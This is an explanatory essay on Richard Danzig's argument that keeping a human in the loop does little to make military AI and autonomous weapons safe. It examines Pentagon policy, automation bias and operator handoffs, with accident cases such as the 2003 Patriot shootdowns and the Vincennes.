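# Richard Danzig's case against relying on a "human in the loop" to make military AI safe

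## What did Danzig claim about keeping humans in the loop?

Modern armed forces use software to find targets, guide weapons and, in some systems, decide when to fire. Officials who defend such systems often promise that a person will stay "in the loop", meaning that the machine may act only after someone approves. Richard Danzig, a lawyer who served as US Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001, doubted that this makes the systems much safer. He explained why in *Technology Roulette*, a report that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in May 2018.

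Since leaving office, Danzig has worked mainly as a consultant to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. He has long been interested in technology that its owners only half understand. An earlier report, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, dealt with America's dependence on insecure computer networks. According to Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, he complained at the report's launch that technologists do not know how people will use their inventions, and that policymakers do not see how those inventions have "changed the game".

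### In, on and out of the loop

The computer in a missile battery defending an air base might classify a fast-moving object on radar as an incoming missile. With a human in the loop, the computer proposes a launch, and an operator must approve it before the battery fires. With a human on the loop, the computer launches by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the computer selects the target and fires without any human input.

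The same battery could run in any of these ways, and they differ most clearly when the operator does nothing. With an operator in the loop, the battery doesn't fire without approval, so an operator who freezes or can't decide in the seconds available may let a real missile through. With an operator on the loop, the battery fires unless it is stopped, so an operator who freezes may let it bring down a friendly aircraft if the computer is wrong. When the operator is out of the loop, their attention makes no difference to that launch.

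The Pentagon's terms for weapons, "semi-autonomous," "operator-supervised" and "fully autonomous," correspond roughly to the three arrangements. People mix these terms up all the time, as Just Security complained in July 2026. In his executive summary, Danzig uses "humans in the loop" without defining it and applies it to operations with new technologies in general, so his claim probably covers more than the approval of single shots.

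### From superiority to loss of control

Danzig wrote for people whose job is to stay ahead of rivals. When CNAS announced the report's launch, it described the report as accepting military technological superiority as a proper priority. Danzig begins by distinguishing superiority from security, since a country with the best weapons in the world can still be harmed by them.

Danzig is worried about loss of control, in which a military fails to govern what its own technology does. He draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems to reason about newer technologies: artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms). He describes the technologies that worry him as complex, opaque, novel and interactive. The missile battery shows why each property matters. It has many parts, so small faults can combine. Its operators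 cannot see why the software classified an object as it did. Nobody has used it in a war, so its record is short. It exchanges data with other radars and batteries, whose behaviour its designers did not control.

Danzig argues that it is most reasonable to expect accidents, emergent effects and sabotage from such technologies. An emergent effect is an unplanned result of parts or systems interacting, even when each works as designed. For example, two batteries from different manufacturers might both pass every test, but one's radar signals might cause the other's software to register an attack. Danzig writes that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates", and that this will happen more than once.

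Deterrence, the usual American answer to danger, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", in Danzig's words. He grants that superiority strengthens deterrence, but a threat of retaliation only works on people who are choosing whether to attack. It has no effect on a faulty sensor or a coding error. The argument fits sabotage badly, since saboteurs are malevolent and some of them may well fear retaliation. It is sound for accidents and emergent effects, and CNAS's launch announcement limits it to those two.

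Accidents can also make deterrence harder. In an interview recorded in July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig imagined a cyberattack carried out by a rival's AI system. The leaders of the country attacked would have to choose a response without knowing whether the attack was deliberate, a malfunction or something like an escape from a laboratory.

Danzig also argues that new military technology almost always spreads soon after its invention, and that it spreads to states and groups whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded than America's. Each new owner adds to the number of systems that can interact. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, a June 2018 article based on an interview with him, lists the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as technologies on which the United States could not keep a monopoly.

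Together, these steps lead to an uncomfortable conclusion for Danzig's audience: pursuing superiority is likely to raise the risk of losing control. If someone objected that a country with a comfortable lead has room to be careful, Danzig would have to answer that leads are short and that a rival's accidents can also harm the United States, for example if the rival mistakenly releases a pathogen or computer virus that spreads there.

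Danzig also claims that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, and that there is no apparent way to eliminate them or even keep them from growing.

Danzig rejects the obvious remedy of keeping a human in the loop, which would let machines do the work and leave a person in charge of the final step. He gives this one sentence in the summary, then turns to what he thinks can help: planning for failures, designing systems that recover from them, and working with adversaries to prevent them.

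Danzig's larger argument therefore depends only partly on this claim. Even if human approval worked very well in American weapons, less careful militaries would still have accidents, and failures would remain in technologies where there is no single decision to approve. Conversely, someone could accept everything Danzig says about complexity and proliferation and still think that a well-trained operator catches a good share of errors. Whether operators do so is an empirical question that the rest of his argument does not settle.

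### "Little and declining benefit"

Danzig writes that keeping humans in the loop, "an often referenced recourse", "appears on inspection to be of little and declining benefit". His wording is more careful than the way others have used it.

"Little" describes the benefit of a human check as of 2018, and implies that there is some. "Declining" is a forecast, and the summary gives no date or rate for it. The two claims need different evidence, so a reader could consistently accept one and reject the other. Accidents with systems already in service help show whether the benefit is small. Whether it declines depends on how fast and how opaque future systems become, and on whether militaries get better at training operators and designing their screens.

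The sentence is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Without reliable estimates of the risks, nobody can say precisely what share of them a human check removes.

Danzig's sentence appears in a passage about accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, so the natural reading is that human approval does little to prevent those. It doesn't address the other reasons armies have to want a person's approval before a weapon fires. Someone must be legally accountable for the decision, and many people think it wrong to leave killing to a machine even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

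Danzig thinks the human adds little, but he does not conclude that the military should remove the operator to save time, or that governments should ban these weapons as uncontrollable. Removing the operator would make sense only if the drawbacks of having one outweighed even a small benefit, and the summary does not compare the two. He calls for norms and treaties to moderate risks that countries share, but the summary does not propose prohibiting autonomous weapons. By 2025 he was pressing the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, telling ChinaTalk that it did not need a wake-up call but needed "to get out of bed".

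In the same interview he returned to the older theme, saying "We exaggerate the role of humans now". He gave the example of a president who learns from machines that missiles are on their way and has thirty minutes to decide on nuclear retaliation. Systems of that kind are decades older than today's AI, so the weakness Danzig sees in human control predates machine learning, and AI would make it worse.

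Others have stated Danzig's position more strongly than he did. He told Breaking Defense in 2018 that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think", but the interview's headline dropped that qualification and said a human in the loop "can't control AI". The University of Oxford's *Technology Roulette*, the organisers' announcement of a talk he gave there under the report's title, says the American security establishment will "inevitably" lose control, whereas Danzig's summary calls this a reasonable expectation.

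Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on global catastrophic risks, gave CNAS $260,000 for Danzig to revise his draft of the report, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The funder said it shared many of his concerns. CNAS launched the report on 4 June 2018 with a panel that included General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and managers from two government research agencies. Open Philanthropy gave another $400,352 for Danzig to keep presenting the ideas to American officials and to take them to security leaders abroad. The report's title phrase has since appeared in the debate about racing to build superintelligence, for instance in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025).

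### The promise and the rule

Danzig was responding to an assurance from the Pentagon's leaders. Breaking Defense summarised it as a promise that no real weapon would behave like the rogue machines of the *Terminator* films, because a human would always have the final say on lethal force. According to an article from the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, former Secretary of Defense Ash Carter said that the US military would never pursue "true autonomy" and that people would always be in charge of decisions to use lethal force, and General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, repeatedly backed keeping humans in the loop.

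The department's written policy is looser than that. Carter had issued it in November 2012, when he was deputy secretary, as Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The version in force when Danzig wrote, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) with a 2017 amendment, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a human in the loop. That phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The directive also did not ban autonomous weapons, but an office that wanted to build one had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

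Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 text nor its successor makes clear how much human judgment is appropriate or who decides. An operator who approves every launch from the missile battery would presumably meet the standard. A commander might also meet it by judging, on a given night, that only hostile missiles could come from a certain direction, and then switching the battery to automatic.

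Danzig was arguing against a public promise that the department's own rule did not contain. In one respect the rule is closer to his view than the promise was, because it does not rely entirely on the operator. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic testing. But it is still based on the assumption that human judgment, at whatever level is appropriate, is useful, which Danzig questions. It also covers much less than his argument does. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets can fall outside it even if everything an officer knows about the target comes from that program.

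The 2023 version may not last. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule, and argues that the new text should treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if a quick rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and unless the department has replaced the directive since then, the January 2023 text remains in force.

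Congress may meanwhile write the central phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department would also have to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

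## Why would a human with the final say fail to prevent errors?

A law can make a commander responsible for a strike without helping the commander notice that the target is wrong. To catch an error, a person needs evidence that did not come from the machine, time to look at it, a rough idea of how the machine goes wrong, and a willingness to overrule it. Someone who has only been watching also needs to be ready to take over.

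Danzig's executive summary doesn't explain why these conditions would fail. Much of the reasoning attributed to him comes from Sydney Freedberg, a journalist who interviewed him for Breaking Defense and drew the article's scenarios from "Danzig's work and other sources". In a 2022 paper, Danzig explained more of his own thinking and took a more favorable view of human operators than in the sentence he wrote in 2018.

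### Second-hand information

Freedberg argues that a human who relies on computers for information isn't really an independent check. Unlike Napoleon, who could look out over the field at Waterloo, a missile defender today never sees the enemy missile. Computers sort data from radar, infrared sensors, satellites and drones and "fuse" it into one picture. An officer who approves a strike based on that picture could refuse, but has nothing to check the picture against. The article does not quote Danzig making this argument.

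Freedberg's best example is an attack on the American power grid that a cybersecurity program attributes to Russia when North Korea carried it out. The president still decides whether to retaliate, and may carefully weigh the damage, the risk of escalation and the views of allies, but all about the wrong country. The president can veto a strike, but that doesn't correct the software's earlier identification of the attacker. To find the error, someone would need evidence from outside the program, such as an intercepted message.

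*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) explains more generally how information gets lost. Danzig wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with most of the funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper treats software, government offices and markets as the same kind of system. Each reduces reality to a narrow kind of input (bits, entries on a form, prices) and finds patterns in those inputs without understanding what causes them. This makes them fast and powerful, but anything the inputs can't represent is lost before the calculation starts, so an officer who sees only the result will miss it too.

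Danzig thinks a person is useful because they can supply some of the context a machine lacks. When a machine identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile, the operator can ask whether the country is at war and whether there is an alternative to firing. Danzig also compares pairing a human with a machine to two-factor identification, where a thief who has your password still needs your phone. He uses the comparison to argue that a saboteur would have to fool both the human and the machine. But two-factor identification fails if both codes go to the same stolen phone, and an operator who knows only what the screen shows about the aircraft is in roughly that position. The operator knows independently whether the country is at war, but may have no independent knowledge of whether the dot on the radar is an airliner.

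### Time to check

Sometimes the human has no time to look at evidence that would reveal an error. Freedberg imagines software that classifies construction workers carrying pipes as insurgents with rocket launchers, and asks whether the human would have time to double-check "in the press of battle". Danzig's 2022 paper lists slow reactions and slow thinking among the burdens that humans bring to a decision.

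A reviewer can have too little time to check every recommendation properly. The following figures are illustrative and are not Danzig's. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and 1% of them, or ten, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors misses one an hour, and a reviewer who catches 10% misses nine. If a proper check takes two minutes, each hour of operation requires about 33 hours of review, so the unit would need 34 reviewers working without breaks. A single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each recommendation.

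If the lone reviewer instead checked a random 30 recommendations properly and approved the other 970 without checking them, those 30 would contain only 0.3 errors on average. Catching 90% of those would still leave about 9.7 errors an hour, slightly more than if the reviewer glanced at everything and caught one error in ten.

A more accurate machine doesn't necessarily help. If the next version makes 10,000 recommendations an hour and gets only 0.1% wrong, it still produces ten errors an hour, and reviewing an hour's recommendations properly, at two minutes each, would take 333 hours. Danzig forecast that the benefit of a human check would decline as the technology improves, and this is one way that could happen.

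The reviewer would do much better if the software could pick out the 30 most doubtful cases, provided the errors were among them. But the software may well score the men with pipes as a near-certain match.

People who are on the loop face the same problem and have less control. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, argues that the gap between the speed of machines and of human thought helps turn their supervision into "rubber-stamping". Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* warns that speed, complexity and scale often leave no time to challenge the system. Time is not always short, though. The crew of a patrol ship tracking one slow boat has plenty of it, and a government deciding how to answer an attack on its power grid may have days.

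### Errors that don't show

Danzig told Freedberg that the people who make these mistakes are "frequently quite smart", but the systems are so complex and opaque "that there's a limit to our understanding". Freedberg gives the example of a coding error that mixes up inert training ammunition and live rounds. The operator discovers the error only after giving the order to fire. More time to check would not help, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

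Machine learning makes errors harder for a human to catch. A program trained on examples can classify an object as most probably a rocket launcher without showing which features led to that answer. Newer systems can produce an explanation on request, but it may not match the calculation behind the answer. Danzig accepts that most people can use technology without understanding it, as drivers do with their gearboxes. But he thinks opacity is much less tolerable when a person shares a decision with a machine, because that person has to weigh its output against things the machine left out. They need to know what data it uses, what its designers made it prioritise and, above all, that its answers are only probable.

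Designers and regulators need to know more than the operator does. Danzig calls opacity "a powerful enemy of oversight" and doubts that even experts with plenty of time can eliminate it completely, since decades of work on ordinary software have not removed its security flaws. Testing is also limited because, as he argued to Freedberg, a military can't really rehearse what an enemy will do, whereas companies can try out self-driving cars on public roads. An operator in combat may therefore be the first person to encounter a particular failure.

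Maoz (2026), in *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion*, goes further, arguing that people are "effectively flying blind" because they don't understand AI's inner workings. This seems too sweeping. An officer who can see a red cross on a roof doesn't need to know how the software classified the building to recognize a mistake. Officers who don't understand the software may not know why it made an error, but they can't detect the error itself only when they have no other evidence.

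### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Even an operator with good evidence and enough time may go along with the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The term comes from human factors research. Freedberg's article doesn't use it, and neither does Danzig in the remarks quoted there. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that heavy workload, time pressure and high stakes all strengthen this bias, even when a human is formally in the loop.

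The bias is hard to break partly because accepting the system's recommendation is usually the right decision. In the worked example, an operator who approves everything is right 99 times out of 100, and each correct recommendation gives the operator another reason to stop looking closely.

Danzig emphasizes that the human in the loop can also cause errors by rejecting correct machine judgments. His 2022 paper refers to "numerous vivid illustrations" of catastrophes caused this way, and an endnote cites the pages of *Technology Roulette* that discuss them, including the case of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He sees human judgment as burdened by prejudice, fatigue, emotion and pressure from superiors. He objects to the idea that a decision should go to a human because it is important, since this implies that humans are better at such decisions,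 and he sees no sign that they make fewer errors than machines.

A reviewer can do a lot of damage by rejecting correct recommendations. Suppose the careful reviewer in the example, who catches 90% of errors, also rejects 5% of the 990 correct recommendations. Each hour, they stop nine errors and block about 50 correct recommendations. That may be a very good trade if the system proposes air strikes that could wait until tomorrow, but it could be disastrous if the system proposes shots at incoming missiles.

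So telling operators to be more sceptical isn't enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public. It concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good, and that the two may need different remedies.

### The handoff

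In a handoff, an automated system returns control to a person who has only been monitoring it. That person must be attentive, understand what is happening and still have the skill to do the job by hand, and monitoring weakens all three. Freedberg raises this problem in the article on Danzig by citing two accidents, the crash of Air France 447 and the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, but does not attribute the point to Danzig.

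After the Patriot shootdowns, an American general described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*). *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that people who rely on automation may lose the ability to intervene effectively, even if they see that they should.

Even an alert person may fail to prevent errors, because they get control without warning in the situations that engineers found too hard to automate. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran helicopter automation at the manufacturer Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that when designers don't know how to make the machine do something, "we just hand the control back to the human being". Sometimes there is no handoff, because the machine doesn't detect a problem and the person doesn't realise they should step in.

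### The war plans of 1914

Danzig used the outbreak of the First World War to show how people can lose control of a complicated system they only partly understand. Europe's armies had combined railways, telegraphs, mass mobilisation and quick-firing artillery on a scale nobody had tried before. Whoever deployed first would have an advantage, so leaders felt pressure to move before their rivals. Freedberg adds that the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France. The Kaiser formally had the final say, but his generals had left him only one option and told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

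According to HistoryNet, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told the Kaiser that the arrangements could not be altered, but he never asked the railway staff whether a change was possible. The General Staff had prepared a plan for an attack in the east, and the railway planners practised rerouting trains every year to suit a changed strategic situation. Historians have also challenged the broader idea that mobilisation timetables caused an accidental war in Europe.

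If that is right, the Kaiser's main problem was that he depended on one adviser to tell him what the plan allowed. The episode is then fairly good evidence for Freedberg's point about second-hand information, but weak evidence that systems become too complex to control.

Parts of the comparison apply well to software. Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, wrote the violation of Belgian and Dutch neutrality into his operational plans, and 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* describes the General Staff's war planning as the real threat to political control. An engineer who sets the threshold at which a radar contact counts as hostile also makes a policy decision before any operator uses the system. The pressure to act first also applies. Freedberg notes that a cyber weapon exploits specific flaws in its target, so an attacker who sees the enemy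 patching them must use the weapon or lose it.

In other respects, software is different. Programmers can often change code much faster than a military staff could redo railway timetables that had taken a year to prepare, and Freedberg suggests that an AI might have found the option the Kaiser wanted. But the Kaiser could have sent for officers who understood the trains, while perhaps nobody understands a large neural network that well. He also had time to argue with Moltke, so we can learn little from 1914 about decisions made in seconds.

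### What training and better screens could change

Automation bias looks the easiest to reduce. The participants from the Military Academy were less prone to it than the public, and *What is Human in Judgment?* concludes that training in decision-making and AI can lower the risk. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces the bias to technical design and organisations as well as users, so training is only part of the answer.

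Design can also make the handoff from computer to human easier. Cherepinsky's team built a system that stays on whether the pilot or the computer is flying, and that returns a task only when the pilot is ready for it. This is sensible for a helicopter that can hold its course for a minute while the pilot gets ready, but less useful against a missile that will arrive within that minute. The approach also requires expert operators, and Freedberg observes that military operators are often newly trained 18-year-olds or officers who change jobs before they become experts.

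Better displays would make the software only partly less opaque. They could show how confident it is and which sensors it used, but not that someone mislabelled the ammunition. Developers have to find that kind of error, and operators can't make them look for it. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines four military cases and finds that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how software added to the risk of accidents.

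Reviewers would still lack time. Even if training halved the two-minute check, reviewing the 1,000 recommendations from each hour of operation would take about 17 hours. A commander could add reviewers or slow the system down, but slowing it would give up some of the speed that made it worth buying.

The operator would also still depend on the machine's information, because no one can learn to see data that never reaches the screen. The remedy is a second source that doesn't pass through the same software, such as a separate sensor or a person on the ground. A government could wait for such a source before retaliating for a suspected attack on its power grid, but it could hardly find one for every recommendation from a system that makes 1,000 an hour.

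## What do accidents and experiments show about human oversight?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that detects, classifies and shoots at aircraft and missiles. Its operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. People took part in both decisions to fire, and in one case a second battery had supported the first one's warning.

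John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how crews came to rely on the Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. The Patriot's designers took the mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets to mistake for missiles. The Patriot operates lower, in crowded skies, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of this kind of automation, but it had no effect.

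### A Tornado over Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the battery sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed both men on board the Tornado.

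According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in the Army report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Perhaps the two figures are measured from different moments.

The Patriot crew could check very little that did not come through the Patriot itself. The computer had compared the Tornado's flight path with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its own crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. It therefore sent no reply, which seemed to confirm that the aircraft was a missile. The battery couldn't try the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it, though a power failure would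 presumably have prevented that reply too.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry concluded that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. Waiting would probably also have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the software would have reclassified it. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

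According to the inquiry, the crew made the decision and fired, so a human was in the loop in this case. Hawley's account suggests that Patriot units were generally running in automatic mode at the time. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved firing at a misidentified target.

### A missile that didn't exist

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries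 were in automatic mode, the system fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In this version, an officer approved the launch without knowing it. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

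US Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differ from the previous account, including on whether the command centre meant to fire. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery also identified it as a missile and decided that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details.

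The second battery seemed to provide the independent confirmation that the first one needed. But it used the same kind of radar and software, and *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the crews mistook an effect of the fault for confirmation that the missile was real.

### What the investigators blamed

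An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, blamed the IFF system, which had also performed badly in exercises, and poor sharing of data between air defence systems. It also blamed a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in which the Patriot was being used. It proposed giving operators more involvement and control, which is nearly the opposite of what Danzig concluded about human checks in general.

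Hawley's view is closer to Danzig's. After 1991 the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Tests had shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't include this warning. Hawley calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", and doubts that even well-trained people can reliably supervise one. When the Army later tested new Patriot software, the conditions that had led to the shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent". But the test unit's training had gone badly, so the results don't show what a well-prepared crew could do.

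Stricter human control also made the Patriot less able to stop missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often no time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is coming. Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed the Patriot from combat, and that luckily no more missiles came.

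The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. They also shot down the two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 flights. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the alarms. An operator who understood this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, even from a system that was almost always right about aircraft.

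None of these investigations reports how many false tracks the crews noticed and left alone. The two shootdowns are compatible with the crews having rejected 18 other false tracks, which would mean they caught 90% of the errors, or with their having rejected none. People do sometimes catch false alarms, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. But accident inquiries start from alarms that somebody believed, so accidents are good evidence of how a human check fails but poor evidence of how often it does.

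### The Vincennes and Air France 447

In the *Vincennes* case, which Danzig cites, people erred even though the machine's data were right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser, in the middle of a fight with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, the Navy's counterpart to the Patriot, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. CSET writes that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian, while *Machine Failing* says only that the system's data were accurate.

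Aegis may have contributed to the crew's mistake. In one reconstruction, it automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have got the altitude of the wrong plane. So "human error" may be too simple a description, even though the data on the airliner were correct.

Air France Flight 447 crashed after its pilots had to take over from the autopilot. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice on the aircraft led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise it, although the computer was warning them. CSET blames the number of alerts in the cockpit and the way automation had reduced pilots' practice at flying in difficult conditions. Airline pilots are highly trained, so it's hard to blame this kind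 of failure only on short military courses. But automation has made flying much safer overall, and one crash can't show that a pilot with an autopilot does worse than either would alone.

### Two services, two habits

CSET compared how the Army uses Patriot and how the Navy uses Aegis, two air-defense systems that can do nearly the same things automatically, up to and including launching a missile. The Army made automatic engagement the default in its 2002 guidance and encouraged crews in training to trust the system. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warned them in a 1991 manual that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty. CSET concludes that training and doctrine change how far crews defer to the machine.

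This is the best qualification of Danzig's claim, because it means the value of a human check depends partly on choices that an armed service can change. The Army seems to have agreed. After 2003 it tested a new coordination centre for Patriot units, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves.

But the *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, and the Navy's scepticism also had limits. The same 1991 manual told sailors that if they were short of time and could not get a correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew made much the same assumption about the Tornado.

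A newer case also counts against the Navy's approach. In December 2024 the USS *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), one crew saw the missile coming and ejected before it hit, and the other missile passed just behind its target. The ship's IFF had been malfunctioning for weeks, and the data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch wrongly believed that both systems were working properly and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that colleagues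 had not challenged the mistake strongly enough.

CSET's comparison shows that a service can push its crews to trust the machine or to trust their own judgment. It doesn't show which is safer, because it covers only a few accidents from each service, the two services work in different conditions, and CSET gives no accident rates.

### Mistakes made years earlier

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who wrote *Machine Failing*, thinks investigators focus too much on the final minutes before an accident. Contractors have usually developed military software in a fixed order, from written requirements to design to testing, and its operators try it only near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design.

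In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, urged his employer RCA, which was building Aegis, to add an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the rate themselves during a battle. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army gave it to soldiers anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made the 2003 shootdowns much less likely, because the IFF problems left crews little time or information for overruling the computer.

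If Ding is right, an operator's actions in the last minute matter less than the designers' decisions ten years before. This supports Danzig's call for safer design and his doubts about relying on the operator. It fits less well with his emphasis on emergent effects. The false track that led to White's death was probably an emergent effect, but testers already knew that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody had fixed the problem. Ding's argument also gives a reason to doubt that human checks must become less useful. An indicator that showed the airliner climbing might have made the crew of the *Vincennes* much better at checking their own assumptions.

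Ding's evidence has a gap, though. The same development process produced the Patriots that hit Iraqi missiles and the ones that hit friendly aircraft, so it can't by itself explain why particular engagements went wrong. Ding's one contrasting case is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops its programs in short cycles with the people who use them. When its flight-planning tool began to fail under the load during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team used feedback from the operations centre to make several fixes within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but it was one mission, and a scheduling error is less likely to kill people than a missile fired at the wrong target.

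### Experiments on trust

Experiments can measure the errors that people catch as well as the ones they miss. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

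A short training course might then do harm by moving recruits from distrust to overconfidence. But the researchers compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, rather than teaching anyone, and those people may have differed in other ways. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 experiment at the US Military Academy, tested people more like those who would use these systems and found less automation bias among them than among the public.

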